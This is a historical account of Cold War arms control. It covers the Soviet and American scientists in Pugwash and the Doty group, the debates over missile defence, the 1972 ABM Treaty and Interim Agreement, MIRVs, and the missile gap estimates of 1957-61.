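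### Physicists and institutes

Physicists were the obvious people to approach, because they had built the Soviet bomb and Soviet leaders listened to them. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy and a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the main centre of Soviet nuclear research. Lev Artsimovich ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme. Both could reach senior officials and worked closely with the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, whom the leadership respected.

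The Academy also had a few specialists on foreign countries. In 1956 it had set up the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO). The institute's director, Anushavan Arzumanian, belonged to the Academy's governing body and was active in Pugwash, according to his obituary in Pugwash (1965). In 1967 the Academy added an institute for the study of the United States under Georgi Arbatov, a former staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Specialists at both institutes could explain American debates to Soviet officials, but they could not check American arguments against data on Soviet weapons because the military did not share it with them. In the mid-1960s many Soviet participants in Pugwash, including some who read English well, did not know the Western literature on strategy.

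### Ruina's proposal

In 1963 Jack Ruina left ARPA, which sponsored American research on missile defence. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union limit such defences. By the usual account, the Soviet scientists at first suspected a translation error, because it made no sense to them that an American weapons expert would want both countries to stay undefended.

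Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist and JASON member, argued in "Ballistic Missile Defence and the Arms Race" that a nationwide defence would make a rival build more missiles, as the theory of stability implied. The rival could not know how well the defence would work, so it would have to assume that the defence would work well.

Millionshchikov described the Soviet reaction almost four years later at a meeting in Moscow, recorded confidentially in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. He said the Soviet scientists had opposed the proposal and had not thought it necessary even to analyse it. They assumed that nobody could ban defensive weapons without also dealing with offensive ones. Memories of the war were too vivid, he said, and a ban on defences alone was something "we could not put to our own public, let alone to ourselves".

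His explanation suggests that translation was a small part of the difficulty. The Soviet scientists understood what Ruina wanted and thought it was wrong. Their objection was reasonable, because in 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and a ban on defences alone would have left Soviet cities exposed to a much larger force than the one facing American cities. In October of that year General Nikolai Talensky, a retired officer who attended Pugwash conferences, published the best-known Soviet case for missile defence, arguing that it let a country rely on its own efforts instead of the other side's goodwill.

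Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that the American government also officially proposed renouncing missile defences, on 16 January 1964. According to Nazarkin (2021), Moscow refused, and the American reasons reached Soviet leaders only in the long run. If Dobrynin's date is right, Moscow heard the idea from American officials at about the time Soviet scientists heard it from Ruina.

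### The Doty group

Pugwash conferences lasted a few days and covered many subjects, which left little time to change settled views. Some Americans wanted a smaller group that would meet repeatedly. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, efforts to organise one began in 1961, and Donald Brennan, the editor of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, led them in 1962. Paul Doty took over in 1963, when the Ford Foundation agreed to fund the project, and ran it until 1975. Members called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study.

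Doty's Americans and Millionshchikov's group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, and then in Moscow the following year. Contact then became less frequent, partly because of the Vietnam War. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalls that the group met at the Presidium of the Soviet Academy and elsewhere. These meetings gave the Americans regular access to the Academy's most senior members. Drawing on archives that scholars had not systematically used before, Kubbig (1998) concludes that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limits.

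### Moscow, December 1967

In December 1967 the group met for three days in Moscow. The American participants were Doty, Wiesner, Ruina, the chemist Franklin Long, the weapons analyst George Rathjens, the group's secretary Benjamin Brown, and Henry Kissinger, then still a Harvard professor.

They travelled as private citizens, but officials had briefed them on 5 December. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the specialists on the Soviet Union at the briefing thought the most useful outcome would be getting the Soviet government into official talks. Washington had suggested a meeting, but Moscow had not set a date. The officials also wanted to learn the purpose of several new Soviet weapons, including the Tallinn system, a network of interceptors that might have been meant to stop either bombers or missiles. Foy Kohler, a State Department official and former ambassador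 to Moscow, advised the group to avoid any formal link with the embassy, even for an interpreter.

The Soviet government was present more directly. Ten Soviet participants sat at the table, most of them scientists, along with Arbatov and the historian Vladimir Khvostov. Nine more men sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion, according to the American Academy's record. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies eight of them, including a colonel general from the General Staff who dealt with disarmament, a first deputy defence minister, an official of the commission that ran the arms industry, and a KGB colonel on the Soviet Academy's staff.

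The Americans had changed their position since Udaipur. In his discussion paper, which the Soviet side had read in translation, Wiesner wrote that Americans had earlier proposed a ban on defences and that the Soviet preference for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together was "the practical problem" to discuss. He listed four courses: let the arms race continue, ban defences and freeze offensive weapons, ban defences and cut offensive weapons, or limit both kinds. Khvostov chose the last. Several other Soviet participants welcomed that the Americans were willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, and Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with the change.

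The Soviet experts did not accept the American theory about defences. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, said improving defences was perfectly moral at every level of armament. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace specialist, thought designers would keep making missiles more accurate and powerful whatever the enemy's defences were, but conceded that defences might affect the number of missiles. Two days earlier, Shchukin had asked whether missile defences had led to missiles with several warheads. Rathjens replied that the United States was already developing such missiles in response to Soviet defences, though he said this might be an overreaction.

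Shchukin also criticised the American idea of a "thin" defence, which would cover a whole country but stop only a few missiles. The Americans had explained that their thin system was meant for a small nuclear power such as China. Shchukin said that if a thin defence did not affect the balance between the superpowers, it would be a cobweb that protected nobody. He thought any defence against third countries was bound to be ambiguous, and Wiesner and Ruina had been telling their own government something similar.

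Doty tried for something more definite. He said the United States made no secret of having about 2,200 missiles and bombers, and asked whether there was a level at which the Soviet Union would also stop if the United States stayed at that number. Millionshchikov answered with remarks about confidence, the Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan, and Vietnam. Rathjens made what the record calls an "earnest plea" for information about the purpose of the Tallinn system and other weapons, but nobody gave him any. The discussion of Vietnam took up the second day and part of the third. When Doty asked whether talks on strategic weapons had to wait for the war to end, there was a long pause, and then Millionshchikov returned to the list of questions for future study.

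The final list had eleven questions, including how to limit missile defences and what each side could check without inspectors. Millionshchikov said it was too early to put these questions to his government. He explained that a leader would examine him like a student, and that he did not yet have the answers.

### What the Soviet civilians knew

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's most eminent scientists, told the meeting that American bases with rockets surrounded his country, and mentioned Lebanon and Spain. Several Americans corrected him, saying there were no missiles on the foreign bases. He then turned to the aircraft there, which could carry nuclear weapons. The mistake mattered because Kapitsa was supposed to help his government judge the strategic balance.

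The best-known story about Soviet secrecy comes from John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973), an early history of SALT. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and said the Americans need not reveal what they knew about Soviet weapons to the Soviet civilian delegates, because such things were a matter for the military. The story rests on American recollection, so the exact words may be unreliable, but it fits other evidence about Soviet diplomats. Dobrynin later recalled that for most of his time as ambassador the military did not know him personally. Moscow instructed him to hold firm on a point without explaining what it really cared about, and he sometimes questioned American officials about weapons for his own information.

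Some Soviet civilians were well informed about weapons. Shchukin, who sat among the scientists in 1967 and later joined the SALT delegation, was also a lieutenant general in the engineering service and deputy head of the commission that ran the arms industry, so he knew the weapons as well as almost anyone. The main division was between people with access to weapons programmes, who had the least freedom to talk, and everyone else, including diplomats, the staff of the new institutes and some very distinguished physicists.

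In the seismic talks at Geneva, Soviet experts brought their own measurements and contested the American figures line by line. Nobody could do this for missile forces. During the first SALT negotiations, the Soviet side gave no figures for its own weapons, so both delegations worked from American estimates of Soviet forces and often used American names for Soviet missiles.

### Whether the scientists changed Soviet policy

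In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traces the treaty to the American arms control community, and argues that this community in effect created a counterpart in Moscow. American ideas reached Soviet scientists and analysts through conferences, publications and finally the negotiations, and these experts could then recommend the ideas to their own leaders.

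Rani reviews the most detailed evidence for this, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista collected. Two American scientists who knew the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation found him deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders learned of the dispute. Keldysh later spoke in favour of a strategy based on deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist appealed directly to the leaders about missile defence.

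American scientists have mostly taken their influence for granted. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government, but its source is a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had helped to brief the Doty group in 1967. He was well placed to hear about such things, but from the American side. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists told their American colleagues that American physicists had been crucial in convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The committee wanted American help against President Reagan's new missile defence programme, so it had a reason to praise the earlier episode. Its claim is also about what physicists came to believe, which is easier to establish than what persuaded the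 Politburo.

The other explanation is that Soviet leaders had their own reasons and found the scientists useful. Defences were expensive, and the system around Moscow was performing poorly. If the leaders' technical advisers had concluded that no defence would work against a large American attack, the leaders would lose little by giving one up and would gain a major agreement with the United States. Kohler told the Doty group in 1967 that Premier Kosygin was conscious of military costs and that Soviet civilians and officers seemed to be debating them at a very high level. On this view, the leaders may have adopted American language about stability mainly to show that they were ready to negotiate. Rani considers it about as likely that the leaders agreed because of technical pessimism as that the scientists' strategic argument was needed to persuade them.

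The record of the Moscow meeting counts against the stronger versions of Adler's argument, but it does not settle the question. Nearly four years after Udaipur, nobody on the Soviet side endorsed a ban on defences, while the Americans had changed their position. This evidence is limited, because a Soviet scientist who had privately changed his mind would have been unlikely to say so in front of a deputy defence minister. Millionshchikov may also have exaggerated the Soviet rejection of 1964 in order to welcome the American concession. At most, the record shows that by the end of 1967 the Soviet scientists understood the American argument well enough to raise good objections to it, and that the officials in the back row had heard it too.

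Soviet weapons designers had their own reason to doubt missile defence, because they could see that decoys defeated their interceptors. They were less likely to conclude by themselves that a defence that worked would be dangerous. That argument came from abroad, and Soviet leaders could sign the ABM Treaty without believing it.

### Unequal expert communities

The United States had a large civilian community of arms control experts and the Soviet Union had hardly any, so American concepts tended to define what the two sides discussed. In January 1967 Pugwash printed a Soviet list of problems for study (Pugwash, 1967). It put the "necessity and reality of disarmament" first, because many people in the West thought disarmament unnecessary and impossible, then listed trust, control, the nuclear umbrella, military bases abroad and the economic effects of militarism. It mentioned neither missile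 defence nor the stability of deterrence. In 1969 the American physicist Bernard Feld drafted proposals for that year's conference, which Soviet scientists would host at Sochi. His *Proposals for Sochi agenda* (Feld, 1969) began with the number of missiles needed for deterrence and a stable balance, followed by the problems of a freeze on offensive and defensive weapons.

Soviet participants still shaped the outcome through what they refused. They made the Americans link offence and defence, and they kept inspection out of the first stage of any agreement. During SALT, the Soviet side pressed for a treaty on defences alone, which it had rejected in 1964, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles and had more to lose from limits on them.

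Soviet consent to limits on missile defence came late. Wiesner argued in Moscow that it is easier to stop something that has not yet started, but by then the Soviet Union was building a defence around its capital, the United States had decided to deploy a thin one, and American engineers were developing multiple warheads. If Soviet officials had had their own strategists in 1964, they might have criticised Ruina's proposal in detail within months and offered a better one, or they might have refused it anyway. A government far behind in missiles has good reason to postpone limits until it catches up, however many experts it employs, and in June 1967 Kosygin still firmly defended missile defence when he met Johnson at Glassboro.

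When agreement did come, it could be shallow, because two governments can sign the same limits for different reasons. In the 1960s Soviet military planners still expected to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming, which strategic stability is supposed to make unnecessary. Soviet strategy did move toward deterrence during the decade, but Rani notes that much of the pressure came from the military itself. The American scientists had little chance to find out how far the change went, because they had spent years explaining their theory to physicists while the officers who would decide how to use Soviet missiles listened without speaking.

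## Missile defence and the SALT agreements, 1964 to 1972

Nine months after Ruina put his proposal to the Soviet scientists at Udaipur, two former Kennedy officials, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, made the case against missile defence to the American public in *Scientific American*. Their article, *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), was mainly about testing, but they also discussed missile defence because some supporters of testing said the United States needed more atmospheric tests to develop a missile defence system.

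### The case against missile defence

Wiesner and York wrote that the defenders won the Battle of Britain by shooting down about one bomber in ten, because at that rate each German aircraft delivered only ten loads of bombs on average. An attacker with thermonuclear missiles might have ten for every important target and need only one to get through. A defence that stopped nine in ten would therefore fail.

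Defenders also started late, because they could not design an interceptor until they knew something about the missile. Missile designers had already responded to Nike Zeus with decoys and rockets that released several warheads. Nike Zeus would not have provided full protection until around 1970, and then only against the missiles of the early 1960s.

Like the Cambridge arms controllers, Wiesner and York thought a working defence would be dangerous if only one country had it. They estimated that a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s and about 100 million by 1964, although American forces had grown stronger throughout. They judged that this dilemma had "no technical solution".

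The two men assured readers that secret information would not change their argument, but readers had to take this on trust. The article also had a political use. Wiesner had helped found a group of scientists campaigning for President Johnson against Barry Goldwater, who accused the administration of neglecting new weapons.

### McNamara and the science advisers

In 1961 McNamara wanted to build Nike Zeus around six cities, and Wiesner was among those who opposed him. By the end of 1966 McNamara opposed defending cities against the Soviet Union, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured it. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), missile defence was one of five major issues on which he and the Chiefs still disagreed. By then the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow.

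On 4 January 1967 Johnson heard the Chiefs again, together with York and every man who had been the president's science adviser since Sputnik: Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who then held the post. Walt Rostow's record, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), gives the choices and McNamara's estimates of their cost:

| Choice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| No defence | None |
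| A "thin" defence against a Chinese attack, accidental launches and nuclear blackmail, with some protection for Minuteman | $4.2 billion, probably 25 to 50 per cent more in practice |
| Nike-X, the successor to Nike Zeus, around 25 cities | $13 billion on paper, $20 billion realistically, and $40 billion over ten years |

All five scientists opposed defending the 25 cities. Wiesner said he had spent much of his career on defensive systems and now believed that the offence would always overcome them. York expected the system to put more American lives at risk, because the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. General Earle Wheeler, who spoke for the Chiefs, argued that the system would stabilise the nuclear balance by denying the Soviet Union a successful first strike.

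The scientists were less united about the thin defence. Kistiakowsky thought the pressure to expand it would be irresistible. Killian hoped it would not be necessary, but thought it the most sensible option if politics required a first step. Hornig might support it if it helped negotiations with Moscow.

McNamara called the decision to build a thin defence "marginal" and warned that the project would be almost impossible to stop once begun. He also recalled that, as a new secretary, he had investigated whether American bombers could get through Soviet air defences. The best estimates were that 90 to 95 per cent would, although the Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much on defence as the United States. That evidence may have changed his mind as much as the scientists did.

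### Kosygin's objections

Premier Kosygin answered the American argument when he met Prime Minister Harold Wilson in London in February 1967, according to a State Department official's notes from the British record, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kosygin said he understood how defences could stimulate new offensive weapons, and he agreed that defences were expensive. He objected to the American point that offence was cheaper, which he called a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that countries would neutralise nuclear war if they all perfected their defences, but would spend the savings on offensive missiles if they gave up only defences.

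Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read of the State Department later compiled their exchanges on missile defence in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*. At lunch on the first day, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied as if McNamara had proposed limiting only defences, and complained again about the comparison of costs. *Time* reported that Gromyko gave the usual Soviet answer that his country needed protection against American missiles.

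Johnson assured Kosygin that afternoon, and again two days later, that he meant both kinds of weapon. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second lunch, Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. He offered to bring a delegation of experts to discuss disarmament, but saw little prospect of success until the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East were settled.

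This was partly a misunderstanding, which the Americans had encouraged by asking first for talks on missile defence. But Kosygin had shown in London that he could state the argument accurately, so a clearer explanation from McNamara would probably not have persuaded him.

### The negotiating position of 1968

Johnson did not want to run for re-election in 1968 while the Soviet Union had a missile defence and the United States had none. Morton Halperin, then McNamara's subordinate, recalls in his memoir *Arms Control* (1983) that McNamara agreed to build one in return for three concessions: he could explain the decision in his own words, the United States would make a serious effort to negotiate, and it would give up the system if Moscow agreed to do the same. In September 1967 McNamara announced a thin defence against China, which the Pentagon named Sentinel, in a speech that was mostly a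 warning about the arms race. Nobody seemed troubled, Halperin writes, that the government would give up a defence against China for a treaty that did not limit Chinese missiles.

In 1968 Halperin helped write the first American proposal that followed the approach of *Strategy and Arms Control*, which he had written with Schelling seven years earlier. He worked informally with Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff and Raymond Garthoff of the State Department. He recalled in an oral history published by Daalder and Destler (2001), *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council*, that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took no part in the serious meetings.

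The proposal would have frozen the number of offensive missiles and held missile defences to equal, presumably low, numbers. Earlier American proposals had usually included what Halperin called a "joker", most often a demand for inspection that Moscow was certain to refuse. This one relied on satellites and other intelligence to verify compliance.

The CIA first had to agree to monitor a treaty. It had refused because officials who accused Moscow of cheating would have to reveal how they knew. Its director, Richard Helms, gave way in the spring of 1968, once it was clear that Johnson wanted an agreement.

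The Joint Chiefs had insisted on certainty that the United States would detect any violation. An officer told Halperin that the freeze could therefore not include missile submarines. Halperin asked him for the numbers. By Halperin's later, approximate account, the Soviet Union had nine such submarines and would have about fifty within ten years if nothing limited them. Under a freeze, it might add two or three before the United States was sure of a violation. The officer's rule would have allowed about forty new submarines to avoid the risk of missing two or three. The Chiefs eventually dropped the rule, and for the first time they agreed that a well-designed treaty could improve American security.

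Johnson had announced in July that the two countries would begin talks. On 20 August, as they prepared to announce a summit in Leningrad to open the talks, Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia and Johnson called off the summit. The talks began fifteen months later.

### The Senate fight of 1969

Sentinel became controversial when the Army began choosing sites near large cities. Time's *The ABM* reported Wiesner's objection that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. One of its two types of interceptor would destroy warheads above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion, and the 1963 treaty had banned nuclear explosions in space. David Inglis, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, warned that interceptors might explode accidentally in the ground. Bethe opposed Sentinel but, according to Time, was not worried about its safety, so the scientists disagreed about the argument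 most likely to alarm city residents.

In March 1969 President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which had a dozen sites and would begin by protecting Minuteman silos. This weakened the scientists' case, because defending missiles that a country needed for retaliation was consistent with the theory of stability. Critics now argued mainly that Minuteman did not need Safeguard and that the system would not work, because an attacker could blind it by destroying a few vulnerable radars.

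George Rathjens, who had attended the 1967 Moscow meeting, told senators that about a quarter of an undefended Minuteman force would survive a Soviet attack. Albert Wohlstetter calculated that about 5 per cent would. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America found Wohlstetter's calculations sounder, though it did not judge whether Safeguard was worth building. In another *Scientific American* article, *Military Technology and National Security* (1969), York argued that governments were looking for a technical solution to a political problem.

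Donald Brennan, the editor of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, also supported missile defence. He had moved to Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, and he argued in 1969 that a government should care more about saving its own people than about killing the enemy's. He still wanted agreements with Moscow that limited offensive missiles but left room for defences. He later popularised the abbreviation MAD to ridicule the policy of "mutual assured destruction". His moral objection was close to the one Kosygin had made in London. Brennan and Schelling had begun with the same ideas in 1960, but they took opposite sides on missile defence.

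In August the Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in its favour. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) connects the opposition to a wider revolt, caused by the Vietnam War, against military spending. Senators who wanted to vote against the Pentagon could cite the scientists, but many would have had reasons to vote that way without them.

The close vote changed the Pentagon's negotiating position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, regarded missile defence as an American technical advantage. Once they saw that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites, they wanted a treaty to limit the Soviet Union to two, the number Congress had approved. The State Department and ACDA wanted few sites or none because they thought missile defences were destabilising. The two camps could therefore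 support nearly the same proposal.

### How the two governments negotiated

The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The State Department (1969) instructed the American delegation to explain American strategic thinking and to find out how seriously Soviet leaders took arms control. Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA, led the delegation, which included Paul Nitze, the physicist Harold Brown and General Royal Allison, with Garthoff as a senior adviser. Nitze and Aleksandr Shchukin, the radio engineer on the Soviet delegation, later worked on limits for radars, which were hard to set because a large radar can serve either air defence or missile defence.

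In April 1970 the Americans proposed only one or two defensive sites for each country, and the Soviet side accepted low limits in principle. After that summer's Senate debate, Laird and Packard thought Congress might pay for more sites if the sites protected missile silos, so they changed their minds. In 1971 they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The delegations spent most of a year on this demand and a later one for two American sites to one. The Pentagon then suggested placing interceptors beside every American silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

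The larger deadlock was over whether to limit offensive missiles too, as Washington insisted. Kissinger resolved it in private meetings with Ambassador Dobrynin that he concealed from Smith's delegation. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would sign a treaty on defences together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Smith learned of the agreement only shortly before the announcement.

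The private channel got the talks moving and gave Kissinger the authority to trade one issue against another. But he also used it to settle technical questions without the people who had studied them. He had not made clear in his meetings with Dobrynin whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles, so the delegation had to argue for their inclusion afterwards. Nixon and Kissinger settled the last points with Soviet leaders in Moscow in May 1972, while most of the American experts waited in Helsinki. Halperin considers Kissinger's role essential but thinks he did not need to withhold information from his colleagues.

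### The terms

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, unlike the five-year Interim Agreement, had no end date.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers if older launchers are dismantled | 710 | 950 |
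| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The American figure of 1,054 ICBMs consists of 1,000 Minuteman and 54 older Titan missiles, although Cameron gives 1,056. Each country was allowed to defend its capital and one field of ICBMs. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

The treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. According to Maurer, it allowed laboratory research because the Pentagon wanted to keep its lead in the technology. Pentagon and National Security Council officials also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, which Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. Smith's side saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon, while Laird's side saw it as a pause until Congress would pay for a better missile defence system.

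In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's staff expected critics to say that the treaty gave the United States a worthless defence of its missiles and a useless defence of Washington, and did not reduce the Soviet threat. The United States never built the Washington site.

### Several warheads on one missile

The Interim Agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), the separately aimed warheads that one missile could now carry. American engineers had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, as Wiesner and York had predicted in general terms. MIRVs could also be used against missile silos.

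Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must fire all 100 to destroy 70 on average, which leaves it with none and its enemy with 30. If every missile carries three warheads that can be aimed at separate targets (MIRVs), the attacker can destroy the same 70 with only 34 missiles. It keeps 66 missiles with 198 warheads, and its enemy keeps 30 missiles with 90 warheads. The attacker could also aim two warheads at every silo. Each silo would then have a 0.09 chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.3), so the attacker would destroy 91 missiles with 67 and keep 33. MIRVs therefore give both governments more reason to fire first.

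Arms controllers wanted to stop MIRVs before flight testing was finished. Satellites could be used to count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Flight tests could be observed from a distance, and no commander would rely on an untested weapon. The United States had begun MIRV flight tests in August 1968 and continued them throughout the delay in talks that followed the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Halperin's 1968 proposal had not limited MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge Nixon to seek a joint halt to testing and deployment.

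Each government made a proposal that spring that the other could easily refuse. The United States offered to ban MIRV tests and deployment but demanded inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Pentagon wanted and Moscow had always rejected. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. This would have let it catch up, and the United States could not have verified a ban on production. In June the US Air Force put its first MIRVed missiles into service.

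The experts also lost because few powerful officials wanted to give up an American lead. Cameron writes that the administration accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because it expected to have about 3,200 MIRVs by 1977. Laird made new weapons a condition of his support for the agreements, and officials believed that a visible technical lead reassured American allies. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs.

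The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By the mid-1980s each had around 10,000 or more. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each country to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Senate never ratified it, though both governments said they would observe its limits. In 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators had spent years arguing over numbers of weapons and neglected the features that made a first strike more tempting, such as accuracy and warheads per target.

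### The end of the ABM Treaty

The United States finished one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. In the 1980s President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included space-based weapons, strained the treaty's limits on testing, but neither country withdrew.

President George W. Bush wanted a defence against smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea, and the treaty stood in the way. According to the National Security Archive, his administration needed Russian cooperation in the autumn of 2001, so it postponed some tests that might have violated the treaty, but it still hoped to be rid of the treaty eventually. In December Bush gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that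 it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead.

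## Where the experts were wrong or made the arms race worse

Between 1957 and 1961, many leading American strategists and scientists mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In September 1961, intelligence analysts concluded that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The American missile force that the Interim Agreement froze in 1972 was larger partly because of this mistake. Some of the experts who had made the mistake later worked to limit the forces it had helped justify.

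### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council asked for a study of how well fallout shelters and other defences would protect civilians from nuclear attack. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, organised a panel, and more than ninety people worked on the study. When Gaither fell ill, Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, and William Foster, who later directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took over. Jerome Wiesner sat on the steering committee.

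The Security Resources Panel (1957) reported on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik, and went well beyond shelters. It judged that the Soviet Union had probably passed the United States in ICBM development, and warned that by 1959 American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. The panel urged the government to raise its planned initial ICBM force from 80 to 600, keep bombers on alert, spread them over more airfields and shelter many of them. These and related measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Shelters and defences for the population would cost another $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

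The panel had direct evidence that the bombers were vulnerable. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Sprague told Eisenhower privately how few of them could have taken off within the probable warning time on a recent day, a figure that came from the bomber command. The forecast for 1959 was much less certain because it depended on estimates of what Soviet factories would produce. The panel admitted in its report that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but it also wrote that the evidence "clearly indicates" a growing threat.

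Eisenhower wanted to avoid both panic and complacency. John Foster Dulles objected that the panel had considered only the military side of the rivalry, and that the United States would lose its European allies if it built shelters only for Americans. At the end of the meeting Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the discussion stayed secret, and newspapers had the report's main points before Christmas.

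### Five hundred missiles

The forecast of a Soviet missile force grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a chapter of which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, and expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 long-range bombers within a few years, roughly the number they thought it would need to attack its American targets. CIA economists then studied photographs of the aircraft's tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, and concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five.

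After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which reproduces a 1968 study by one of the estimators, gives a more favorable account of the analysts, attributing the forecast to Soviet success with shorter-range missiles, Khrushchev's boasts, and the apparent transfer of resources from bombers to missiles. In both accounts, the analysts had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs in large numbers.

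| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| February 1960, Army and Navy dissent | 50 missiles by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

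The September estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Analysts later lowered it further. Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, remembered the true figure as four missiles at one site, compared with about forty American missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* attributes the figure of four to the 1961 intelligence estimate, but the September text does not support this.

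By 1961 satellite photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union to show that most suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. American analysts had noticed that the Soviet Union was testing few long-range missiles, but they had taken the lack of evidence for deployment as a sign of good concealment.

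Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, believed that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. In the summer of 1958 he told Senator Stuart Symington, who took him to see Allen Dulles, the agency's director. The CIA had detected only six tests, and a further check found no others. Convair's experience suggested that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so Lanphier was right that six tests could not fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles. The forecast was wrong, but Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him and made the missile gap a political issue.

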